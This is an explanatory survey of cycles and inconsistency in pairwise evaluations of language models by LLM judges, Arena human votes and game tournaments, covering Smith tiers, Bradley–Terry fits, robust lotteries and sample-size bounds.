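A judge receives a prompt and two answers under arbitrary labels, and names the label of the answer it considers better. Many judges show position bias, a tendency to favor the answer in a particular position, such as the first. The usual remedy is to ask again with the answers swapped. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked four times per pair, twice in each order, and averaged the probabilities the judge gave to the two labels.

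Cycles can arise on a single prompt if the judge prefers A's answer to B's, B's to C's and C's to A's. Combining results across prompts, like combining them across tasks, can also produce a cycle even if the judge ranks the answers consistently on each prompt. Conversely, cycles on single prompts can run in opposite directions and cancel when the results are combined. Combining the votes of several judges can likewise produce a cycle even if each judge is consistent.

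### Twenty models on AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions with a leaderboard that compares every model with one fixed baseline model. Xu and colleagues used stored answers from 20 models to test two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. They looked closely at four trios of models, chosen by how far apart they were on the leaderboard.

A set of verdicts counted as non-transitive if no ranking, even one with ties, could produce it. The researchers treated an average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, so the count includes cases where A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C. They repeated the count without this tie band, which leaves essentially only true cycles. The table gives the share of prompts with non-transitive verdicts.

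| Trio | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Lower two close: GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Upper two close: Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close: Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

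Most of the non-transitive cases involved near-ties. True cycles occurred on fewer than 3% of prompts in every trio, whereas random verdicts would produce them on 25%. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when all three models were close in performance.

A judge that produces few cycles isn't necessarily a good one. On over 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference in at least one of the three pairs depended on the order of the answers, yet it produced few true cycles once both orders were averaged. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward long answers, then decided the outcome. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, because it ranks the answers by length.

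The order of the answers also affected GPT-4-Turbo's judgments. In the closest trio, it preferred the same answer in both orders for all three pairs on 217 prompts. Only one of those prompts was non-transitive, compared with 67 of the other 588. Averaging its judgments over both orders reduced non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased non-transitive cases, because averaging opposite judgments creates many near-ties.

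Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before answering had a mixed effect. In the closest trio, the number of prompts with fully order-independent preferences rose from 217 to 301, but non-transitive cases also rose, from 68 to 153.

For a leaderboard, the result over all prompts matters most. Xu and colleagues compared all 190 pairs among the 20 models and averaged GPT-4-Turbo's probabilities over the prompts. They found no cycle in these averages, so Smith tiers built from them would form an ordinary ranking.

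This is good evidence that contradictions on individual prompts don't necessarily produce contradictions in the leaderboard, but these models were easy to rank. Their win rates against AlpacaEval's baseline ranged from 5.8% to 57.5%, so many pairs were far apart.

When the researchers dropped the safeguards and kept one randomly chosen call per pair and prompt, the results formed a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. This cycle would put at least these three models in one Smith tier, but the tier would reflect the small number of calls as much as the models' performance.

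Even without cycles, the leaderboard's usual aggregate score was unstable. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, and only 20% kept the same rank throughout. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would then predict that GPT-4-Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Small discrepancies like this can reorder models that each face only one opponent, but they don't affect Smith tiers, which don't depend on margins of victory.

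A Bradley–Terry fit to all the pairs also removes the dependence on a baseline. With an adjustment for answer length, its rank correlation with Arena's human votes was 0.964, compared with 0.950 for AlpacaEval's own ranking. On this evidence, comparing every pair matters more than choosing between tiers and scores.

### Filtering out the cycles

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, suspect that poor training data causes judges to give contradictory verdicts. They had a strong model, Qwen2.5-Max, compare each pair of answers in both orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. For each prompt, they then found the strongly connected components, which are the Smith tiers of the answers.

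On prompts with seven answers each, 68% of the answers were in a tier of three or more, not counting tiers in which every pair tied. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would give about 96%. The 68% and Xu and colleagues' much lower 4% to 8% measure different things. If the first and third answers in an otherwise perfect ranking tie, all three end up in one tier, and with seven answers there are many chances for such a tie.

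To clean the data, Yu and colleagues ordered the answers within each tier by their number of wins and dropped every verdict that disagreed with that order, which removed about 20% of the data. They trained one small judge on the full data and another on the filtered data. The share of answers in tiers of three or more was 64.3% for the first and 50.5% for the second. Dropping a random 20% of the data instead had little effect.

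The large gain in consistency raised the judge's agreement with human annotators only slightly, from 66.5% to 67.1%. Qwen2.5-Max agreed with them 68.9% of the time, even though it contradicted itself more than the filtered judge. There may have been little room to improve, since human annotators agree with one another only about 66% of the time in data that Yu and colleagues cite.

The filter also has no way to detect a real trade-off. In a simple three-answer cycle, each answer has one win, so the method labels all three pairs as ties. The judge had to pick a winner for each pair, so none of its verdicts match those labels and the filter discards all three.

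In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) filtered whole prompts instead. They used the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation test with eight categories, and added four paraphrases of each. Two judges, GPT-5 and the smaller M-Prometheus-14B, compared 20 models on every version, which gave 400 complete sets of pairwise results per judge. In each category, the researchers kept the 25 of 50 sets with the fewest short cycles and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to samples of these.

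They used Arena's ranking as the reference. The table converts their distances from it into rank correlations, averaged over the eight categories.

| Method | GPT-5 | M-Prometheus-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no filtering | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Ranking by wins, no filtering | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Bradley–Terry on the sets with the fewest cycles | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Filtering improved the results modestly, but not in every category. It beat the unfiltered fit in five of the eight categories for each judge. On humanities questions with GPT-5, it lowered the correlation from 0.91 to 0.88. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a biased judge can be perfectly consistent, and that filtering can't recover a preference that is truly cyclic.

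They also prove a theorem about how many sets of results are needed. Suppose each verdict among *n* models is right with probability ½ + *p*, independently of the others. For long lists, a majority vote recovers every pairwise result if the number of sets exceeds roughly

$$\frac{4\ln n}{\ln\frac{1}{1-4p^2}}$$

With 20 models and verdicts that are right 70% of the time, this is about 69 sets. Using only sets without any cycle would halve that number, but under these assumptions only about one set in 10²⁵ has no cycle. In practice, one can only keep the sets with fewer cycles, as Huang and colleagues did.

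### Consistency within a run and between runs

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, separate two questions: whether a judge's verdicts are consistent with one another within one run, and whether a second run gives the same ranking. Instead of comparing AI answers, three small open models decided which of two households was more vulnerable to homelessness, or which of two emergency patients to treat first.

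For the first question they used the coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940. If item *i* beats *sᵢ* others, the number of three-item cycles among *n* items is

$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\binom{s_i}{2}$$

This works because every trio without a cycle has exactly one item that beats the other two. The coefficient is 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ, where *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible number of cycles. For the second question, they used Kendall's τ to measure the agreement between the rankings from two runs. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

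The results for 698 families were:

| Judge | Consistency within a run | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.93 |

On all four datasets, Llama was the most consistent within a run and Qwen's rankings agreed most between runs, though on emergency patients the judges' agreement between runs differed by less than 0.003. A judge's rankings can therefore be stable between runs even when many of its judgments within a run contradict each other. The judges ran with very little randomness, so a mistake on one run would often recur on the next.

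Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of trios forming a cycle stayed constant as they added cases. They conclude that the judges' errors don't follow a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced strengths, under which the share should fall quickly as the list grows. This inference is weak because they made the shorter lists by drawing cases at random from the full list, and a random subset has the same expected share of cyclic trios as the full list, whatever causes the cycles.

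They suggest comparing every pair in a sample of about 30 items before running a large evaluation. If consistency is low, more comparisons of the same kind won't help. If consistency is high but separate runs disagree, the evaluation needs more comparisons.

A high coefficient of consistency doesn't guarantee small Smith tiers. Suppose 30 items form a perfect ranking, except that the last one beats the first. Only 28 of the 4,060 trios form cycles, and the coefficient is 0.975, but all 30 items fall into one tier. Anyone planning to publish tiers should calculate them directly on the sample.

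### Several orderings in one judge

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that a language model may apply a different ordering from one call to the next, because it learns from text by millions of people with conflicting values. Its choices, totalled over many calls, could then form a cycle, as voters' choices can in an election. They reject the view that cycles are just noise around one ranking.

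Seven open-weight models compared pairs of items within four sets of 50. Depending on the set, they chose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger city, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings.

If a judge has one ranking with independent noise, and A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the results fell short of this, and in nearly all cases the shortfall was larger than in simulations of a single noisy ranking. This test also detects violations that are not cycles, because A can beat C less often than it should but still more than half the time, which leaves the Smith tiers unchanged. Some cycles did appear, such as when GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than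 a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On each call, the judge uses ordering *k* with probability *πₖ*, and within that ordering it picks at random with probability *αₖ*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

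The mixture usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The highest counts are uncertain because the fit allowed at most five orderings and was less reliable on simulated data with that many.

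Better prediction doesn't show that the orderings are legitimate points of view. Four of the seven models also had several orderings for city populations, where only one ordering is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral dilemmas.

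Several orderings can't explain everything either. One ordering was enough for Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, yet its excess shortfall there was larger than that of GPT-OSS 20B, which had an effective 3.86 orderings. The researchers concede that their method can't separate a mixture of orderings from noise correlated across comparisons, and that they have no independent check on the orderings it finds.

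### Telling error from disagreement

The Smith set can't show whether a cycle comes from error or real disagreement, because both can produce the same verdicts. Yu and colleagues describe three answers that differ in style. From best to worst, the answers rank A-B-C for rigor, B-C-A for richness of content and C-A-B for vividness. A judge that applies a randomly chosen criterion on each call, but guesses on a quarter of the calls, would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 62.5% of the time.

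Suppose a second judge has only one ordering, C-B-A, with Bradley–Terry strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and adds 1.5 to the strength of whichever answer comes first. If the organizers always show the answers in alphabetical order, its verdicts form the same cycle.

| | First judge, any order | Second judge, alphabetical order | Second judge, both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 62.5% | 62% | 35% |
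| B beats C | 62.5% | 62% | 35% |
| C beats A | 62.5% | 62% | 80% |
| Smith tiers | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} | {C}, {B}, {A} |

Repeating the calls can rule out chance. A judge that guesses every time produces a cycle in a quarter of all trios if it compares each pair once. But over 400 calls per pair, a rate of 62% is almost five standard errors from an even split. Repetition still doesn't distinguish the two judges in the table, because both cycles are stable. Huang and colleagues' theorem also implies this, since a majority vote over enough repeated sets recovers the judge's underlying pattern even if it is a cycle.

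Averaging the results from both answer orders distinguishes the two judges, because it removes the second judge's cycle but not the first's. GPT-4-Turbo's record on AlpacaEval looks more like the second judge's, since 67 of its 68 non-transitive cases in the closest trio involved a preference that changed with the order. This doesn't prove that position bias alone is responsible, because order also matters most when two answers are nearly equal.

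To rule out effects of wording and order, Chawla and colleagues repeated their test within each combination of wording and order, so the lower-numbered item always came first or always came second. The weakness of this check is that a fixed order can itself create a cycle when the judge has position bias, as the middle column of the table shows. Their main test pools both orders, which largely cancels a constant bias, but it also pools the four wordings. Averaging the two orders separately for each wording would be a better check.

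Asking the judge about one criterion at a time tests directly whether a cycle comes from real disagreement between criteria. If it does, the first judge should give the order A-B-C when asked only about rigor, and similarly consistent orders for richness and vividness. A cycle caused by position bias would probably remain. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of questions about each answer, which reduced non-transitive cases only from 68 to 64. But the judge still gave one overall verdict, so the conflict between criteria could remain.

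If the separate rankings are consistent, a leaderboard should publish them next to the shared tier, since a reader who needs rigor would want A and one who wants vivid writing would want C. If a cycle disappears when the answers switch places, that evidence doesn't support a shared tier, and the organizers should publish the corrected ranking.

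## Human votes and games between models

People's votes and games between models both give head-to-head results without using a language model as the judge. One analysis of votes from Arena found a single model at the top, and eight models formed a complete order over 31,472 games of Werewolf. A more serious problem with votes than cycles is that one model can beat every other while a large group of voters strongly prefers a different one, which neither Smith tiers nor a single score shows.

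### How Arena turns votes into scores

Voters on Arena don't know which two models they are comparing, and LMArena describes this anonymity as a way to reduce bias. The site doesn't show every pair equally often. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, allows it to show new and leading models more often. A model appears on the leaderboard only once its rating has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

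If votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, uneven sampling would do little harm. Real votes don't, so the best-fitting strengths depend on which pairs meet most. Arena corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that rarely meet. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, give the formula. In an equivalent form, the fit chooses the strengths θ that minimize

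$$\sum_t \frac{\ln\left(1+e^{\theta_{\ell(t)}-\theta_{w(t)}}\right)}{P_t}$$

where *w*(*t*) is the winner of vote *t*, *ℓ*(*t*) is the loser, and *Pₜ* is the probability that Arena shows that pair. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts four times as much.

Arena's scores come out as if every pair of models had met equally often, so they rank the models in order of average vote share against all their rivals. Arena says the scores are unbiased no matter how it samples the pairs. They can still change when models join or leave the list, because the average covers only the rivals on the list at the time.

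Voters can also declare a tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena's published method counts a tie as half a win for each model. If A gets 30 votes, B gets 10 and 60 voters declare a tie, A's share is 60%, although it won three quarters of the decided votes. Pairwise majority ignores the ties and counts a win for A.

LMArena's code can also adjust the scores for answer style, such as length. A simple count of who won each pair does not adjust for style, so if voters like long or heavily formatted answers, giving such answers would help a model in Smith tiers built from raw votes.

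### Do the votes contain cycles?

Arena's leaderboard can't show whether head-to-head results form cycles, because a Bradley–Terry fit always produces an order. Finding cycles requires the win matrix, the table of each model's vote share against each rival.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 37,109 votes on 23 models from April to July 2025. Its maximal lottery, a mix of models that no rival beats on average, gave all its weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro. No rival therefore beats Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it is alone in the top Smith tier unless it tied with another model. The lottery doesn't show whether the other 22 models form cycles.

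Ameli and colleagues found that standard formulas for ties, which use one parameter for all pairs, had errors of more than 10% on Arena's ties. Letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs reduced the errors about a hundredfold, with similar gains for wins and losses. Like the Bradley–Terry model, none of these formulas can reproduce a cycle, so the close fit of the improved ones is indirect evidence that any cycles in the votes consist of narrow wins. The researchers also use the fitted formulas to group models into performance tiers, so the tiers can't reveal a cycle either.

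The choice of ranking method matters more when a cycle does exist. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on head-to-head results and warns that Elo can give inconsistent rankings. Traditional Elo updates the ratings after each contest, so the order of the contests matters. Suppose three models start with equal ratings and play three contests, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With a common step size of 32 points, whichever model won the last contest finishes first, by less than three points. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once, so their order makes no difference.

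### Two electorates with the same win matrix

Haghtalab and colleagues use an example of six models, A to F, to show what a win matrix leaves out. In the first electorate, 60% of users rank them A-B-C-D-E-F and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second electorate has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. Each group's favorite is A, B or C, and every group puts F fourth.

The two electorates produce identical pairwise results, with each model beating every model later in the alphabet by 60% to 40%. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models A to F for both electorates. Smith tiers don't distinguish the electorates either, because they use the same pairwise results and give the same order, with one model per tier.

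Suppose each user tries the three top-ranked models. In the second electorate, every user finds their favorite. In the first, 40% of users try the three models they like least, and their favorite, F, is ranked last.

The researchers use a condition called local stability to detect this. A group *W* of *k* models is locally stable if no model outside it is preferred to all *k* members by more than 1/*k* of users:

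$$\max_{a\notin W}\Pr(\text{a user prefers } a \text{ to every model in } W)\le\frac{1}{k}$$

The top two models pass in the first electorate because the 40% who prefer F are less than half. The top three fail because 40% is more than a third. A ranking is locally stable if its top *k* models pass for every *k*. Moving F up to second place would make the ranking locally stable.

The new ranking would put F above B, C, D and E, although each of them beats F by 60% to 40%. It would contradict these four pairwise results and so do worse on the first test of an honest ranking. It makes sense as a list of models to try in turn, but it will mislead readers about F if they take it as an order of quality.

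To find stable rankings, Haghtalab and colleagues need several comparisons from each user, because the two electorates produce the same win matrix. Their algorithm chooses a small set of models, sets aside the users whom that set serves well, and repeats the process for the rest. One version joins sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models into a ranking, while a simpler one adds a single model per round. The number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly in proportion to *k*.

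The first version is proven only to limit the share of dissatisfied users to about 64/*k*, which rules out nothing for the top 64 models. The simpler version has no such guarantee, so simulations are the main evidence that either works on a list of ordinary length.

The algorithm chooses each comparison based on a user's earlier answers, so the researchers couldn't run it on Arena's existing votes. Instead, they used a public release of about 140,000 votes to simulate users. They took the 20 models with the highest ratings and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a ranking that varied randomly around that category's ranking. Higher values of a parameter φ made users more varied.

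| Scatter within categories | Where the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed |
|---|---|
| Low (φ = 0.1) | Top 4 and top 5 |
| Medium (φ = 0.5) | Top 5 |
| High (φ = 0.9) | No failure reported |

A failure at the top four means that more than a quarter of simulated users preferred one excluded model to all four. Both versions of the new method were stable at every cutoff. The failures show that the top of a standard ranking can omit a model that a sizable group of users prefers to every model included, but they don't show that this happens in Arena's ranking. The result depends on assuming that each user's preferences follow a single category, although many real users ask about several kinds of things.

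### Votes split by language

Khalaf and colleagues have a similar concern about groups of voters, and their example shows how it affects the Smith set. English and Spanish speakers vote on three models, here called X, Y and Z. English speakers prefer X to Y, X to Z and Y to Z, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers also prefer X to Y and Y to Z, but they prefer Z to X, again by 80% to 20%, which completes a cycle.

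If 51% of the votes are in English, X beats Z with 50.6% of the pooled vote, and the Smith tiers are X, Y, Z with one model each. The leaderboard then shows X alone at the top, although 80% of Spanish speakers prefer Z to X. If only 49% of the votes are in English, Z beats X and all three models share a tier, even though the models are the same.

The researchers propose a robust lottery, which protects the group that does worst. In its strictest form, it chooses the probabilities *p* that maximize the lowest win rate in any group *g* against any rival *j*:

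$$\max_p\ \min_{g,\,j}\ \sum_i p(i)\,P_g(i\text{ beats }j)$$

Always choosing X gives a worst-group win rate of 20%, because X beats Z only 20% of the time among Spanish speakers. A lottery that chooses X two thirds of the time and Y one third raises the worst-group win rate to 40%. The lottery uses Y instead of Z because Y beats Z in both languages. The worst-group win rate can never exceed 50%, since a rival could use the same lottery.

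For the real votes, the groups were the four most common prompt languages: English (26,172 votes), Polish (4,842), Russian (3,530) and Chinese (2,565). The pooled lottery gave all its weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the robust lottery also gave weight to DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

The researchers tested the lotteries on a fifth of the votes, which they had left out of the calculation. The robust lottery raised the win rate for the worst-off language and modestly lowered it for the best-off ones. Overall win rates were lower on the new votes than on those used to calculate the lotteries, by about 6 points for the pooled lottery and 2 points for the robust one, so part of the pooled winner's apparent lead was noise. The robust lottery also helped the worst-off group on HUMAINE, a collection of votes that records each voter's ethnic group.

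Their figures on disagreement between languages are less convincing. They report reversal rates of 42% to 47% for the five pairs of models with the most disagreement. A reversal rate is the chance that two randomly chosen votes on a pair come from languages that favor different models. It can't exceed 50%, and it doesn't measure how strongly the languages disagree.

Many of the counts are also very small. English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in 54 votes, while speakers of the other three languages preferred Flash. The Chinese result comes from only five votes. If voters had no real preference between any two models, the English majority would still differ from all three others by chance on one pair in eight, or about 32 of the 253 pairs. The test on new votes is much better evidence that the differences are real.

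One of the five pairs includes the pooled winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On English prompts, which account for 71% of all votes, o4 Mini beat Gemini in 115 comparisons. Gemini won in the other three languages, in a total of 49 comparisons. A pooled top tier can therefore contain only Gemini 2.5 Pro even though it isn't the Condorcet winner among English speakers.

Separate Smith tiers for each language would show such differences, but there are too few votes to support them. Chinese averages only ten votes per pair of models.

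### Werewolf, poker and chess

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports large tournaments in three games on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. In Werewolf, eight players receive secret roles. Two are werewolves, who together eliminate one player each night. The other six form the village team, which includes a seer, who can learn one player's role each night, and a doctor, who can protect one player each night. By day, all surviving players debate and vote on whom to exile.

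The researchers counted a vote for one model over another whenever the first scored higher in the same game. Across 31,472 games, the majority graph for the eight models had no cycle, so each Smith tier holds one model. From first to last, the order was Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 4 and GPT-5 mini.

Four other methods gave the same order:

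- Elo ratings
- The Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals each model beats
- Ranked Pairs, a voting rule that accepts the largest wins first and skips any that would complete a cycle
- A game-theoretic rating that gives more weight to the roles that best separate the models

Part of this agreement was guaranteed, because the Copeland rule and Ranked Pairs always match the majority order when there are no cycles or ties. Only the other two methods could have disagreed.

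Some models ranked next to each other had nearly equal ratings. Gemini 3 Flash had an Elo rating of 124 and GPT-5.2 had 122, with confidence intervals of about ±8 points. The researchers also drew random samples from the games, with repeats allowed. Samples as large as the original set contained 0.047 cycles on average, while samples of 1,000 games contained 2.048, so a much smaller tournament could easily have produced shared tiers by chance.

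They also tried to rank the 28 possible pairs of models as teammates. A method that repeatedly applies maximal lotteries sorted the pairs into six groups, but the researchers considered the results inconclusive. They suggest that missing data may be the reason, since 368 of the 756 possible comparisons had no results. But 336 of those are between pairs that share a model, which their rule excludes, so more games could fill in only the other 32.

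The poker tournament had ten models and 20,000 hands per pairing. To reduce the effect of luck, each pairing replayed the same cards with the seats swapped. The main score was big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. GPT-5.2 led with 46.6. It also won most of its matches against every rival, so it is the Condorcet winner by matches won.

Chips and matches give different results below first place. Grok 4 came third on chips with 27.1, despite having a winning record against only three of its nine rivals, because it had some very large wins, including 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. Pairwise majority on matches would not count the size of those wins, while the chip score doesn't show how few opponents Grok 4 usually beat.

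GPT-5 mini came last by far, losing 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands. It still won most of its matches against Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and lost to the other seven models. If either Gemini model beat any of those seven, the match results contain a cycle. Gemini 3 Flash probably did, because it made a small profit overall. GPT-5 mini would then share a Smith tier with a model that beat it easily. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report checking for cycles only in Werewolf.

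In chess, eleven models played 40 games per pairing. Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1325 and Gemini 3 Flash 1297, well ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 1009. With ratings that far apart, Flash should score about 84% against o3, so a cycle connecting the Gemini models to the rest is unlikely. When the games started from 20 popular openings, the two Gemini models swapped places and the other nine kept the same order.

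### Each game as a voter

The best models differ across the three games. The next table covers the eight models that played all three, with each game treated as one voter. The ranks come from the published chess ratings, poker chips and Werewolf results, while the tiers and mean win rates are new calculations.

| Model | Chess | Poker | Werewolf | Smith tier | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
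| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 33% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 29% |
| GPT-5 mini | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10% |

There is no cycle, even though the poker ranking is very different from the chess and Werewolf rankings. Gemini 3 Pro is the Condorcet winner because it beats every rival in both chess and Werewolf. The mean win rate puts GPT-5.2 first because GPT-5.2 never ranks below third, whereas Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker.

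For a reader who doesn't know which game a model will play, GPT-5.2 is the safer choice, and the mean win rate is the better guide. The Smith tiers correctly show that Gemini 3 Pro wins two games out of three, but they don't show that it ranks near the bottom in the third. The tiers also depend on how the games are counted. If chess from set openings were a fourth voter, the two Gemini models would tie and share the top tier.

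### What votes and games can show

Games have a clear winner, so nobody has to decide whose taste should count, and each pairing can have the same number of contests. But skill at poker or Werewolf is only distantly related to the help most people want from a language model. Arena's votes cover people's real requests, though a vote records only which answer someone preferred, and that answer may be wrong.

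Cycles also have different causes in the two settings. On Arena, a model answers without seeing its rival's answer, so a cycle must come from the voters, the prompts or chance. In a game, a cycle can come from how the models play against each other. Game Arena's poker models saw the full history of up to 100 hands, including the opponent's cards after each hand, and were told to exploit any weaknesses they found. One style of play could therefore beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Such a cycle would not depend on voters, and a shared tier would describe it accurately.

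Both kinds of record still combine different contests. Arena's pooled votes mix languages and types of prompt, and the Werewolf results mix roles such as the werewolf, who has to deceive the village, and the seer, who has to convince it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth overall in Werewolf, but its results as the seer lowered its rating. Game Arena also publishes each model's ratings by role, and these are more useful for choosing a seer than the tiers or the overall score.

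## How much data a tier boundary needs

Smith tiers depend only on which side of 50% each pairwise result falls. If a model's share of wins against one of nine rivals drops from 50.1% to 49.9%, its mean win rate falls by about 0.02 percentage points, but the tiers can change completely. Suppose ten models form a perfect order with one model per tier. Reversing the result between two neighbors only swaps them, but reversing it between two models further apart puts both, and every model ranked between them, into one tier.

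### Comparisons per pair

How many comparisons are enough to get every majority right? Alqithami (2026), in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*, gives a bound. Suppose each pair of *n* models meets in *m* independent comparisons, and let *d* be the margin of the closest pair, meaning the distance between its true win share and 50%. Then

$$P(\text{any wrong majority}) \le n(n-1)\,e^{-2md^2}$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. A majority can be wrong only if the observed share misses the true share by at least *d*, and for one pair the chance of this is at most 2*e*^(−2*md*²). Adding up this bound over all *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs gives the formula, and the Smith tiers are right whenever every majority is right.

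To keep the chance of error below δ, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{\ln\left(n(n-1)/\delta\right)}{2d^2}$$

For ten models and a 5% chance of error, this gives:

| True split in the closest pair | Comparisons per pair | Total for 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 45% (*d* = 0.05) | about 1,500 | about 67,500 |
| 52% to 48% (*d* = 0.02) | about 9,400 | about 422,000 |

These numbers are sufficient, but fewer comparisons can be enough. A normal approximation gives about 930 and 5,800 comparisons per pair, even if all 45 pairs are as close as the closest one. With either method, the number needed per pair depends much more on the margin than on the number of models. Going from ten models to 100 raises the 1,500 figure to only about 2,440, while halving the margin quadruples it.

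Real vote records are much smaller. Khalaf and colleagues used 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, an average of about 147 per pair. With 147 votes per pair, the bound guarantees 95% confidence only if the votes for every pair split at least 68% to 32%, which on Arena's scale is a gap of about 130 points between each model and the next.

Comparisons of the same two models have to be independent, so five paraphrases of one question provide less evidence than five different questions. Results for different pairs can depend on each other, so a score table can use the same task to compare all the models. Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a judge's bias.

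### Settling a boundary without settling every pair

A single boundary needs less data than a full set of tiers. By the same inequality, showing that one model, named in advance, beats each of nine rivals by at least 55% to 45% takes about 1,040 comparisons per pair, or roughly 9,400 in total, compared with 67,500 for a full set of tiers.

Alqithami applies this idea to the uncovered set, the stricter alternative to the Smith set. The method puts a confidence interval around every pairwise win share, wide enough that all the intervals are likely to contain the true shares. A result counts as settled if its interval lies entirely on one side of 50%. With 12 models and 256 comparisons per pair, the winner needs an observed share above 62.4% for the result to be settled. A model certainly belongs to the uncovered set if settled wins lead from it to every other model in at most two steps, and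 certainly doesn't if the settled results show that a rival covers it.

In some simulated tournaments of 12 and 24 models, one or three models were clearly strongest and the rest were close in strength. With 256 comparisons per pair, the method identified the uncovered set in all 1,024 of these runs, although some pairs remained unsettled in every run. It did less well on 36 sets of real votes from elections and surveys. Given a tenth of the votes, it could not determine membership in 79% of individual cases.

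The same approach works for Smith tiers. A group is certainly the top tier if each member has a settled win over every outsider and a chain of settled wins leads from each member to every other member. Close results elsewhere on the list don't change this.

### Are the tasks the target or a sample?

A suite of ten tasks gives each pair of models ten comparisons, not 1,500. With ten models, the bound never falls below 61%, even at the largest possible margin, so it provides no useful guarantee. Whether this is a problem depends on what the tasks represent.

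Sometimes the tested tasks are the only ones that matter, such as the ten jobs a company wants to automate. If A is really better than B at six of them, no other tasks can overturn its majority. But the scores on each task are still uncertain. Suppose A leads B by 83 to 80 on a task with 100 questions, with nine that only A got right and six that only B got right. The standard error of A's lead is 3.9 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 1,500 questions on that task.

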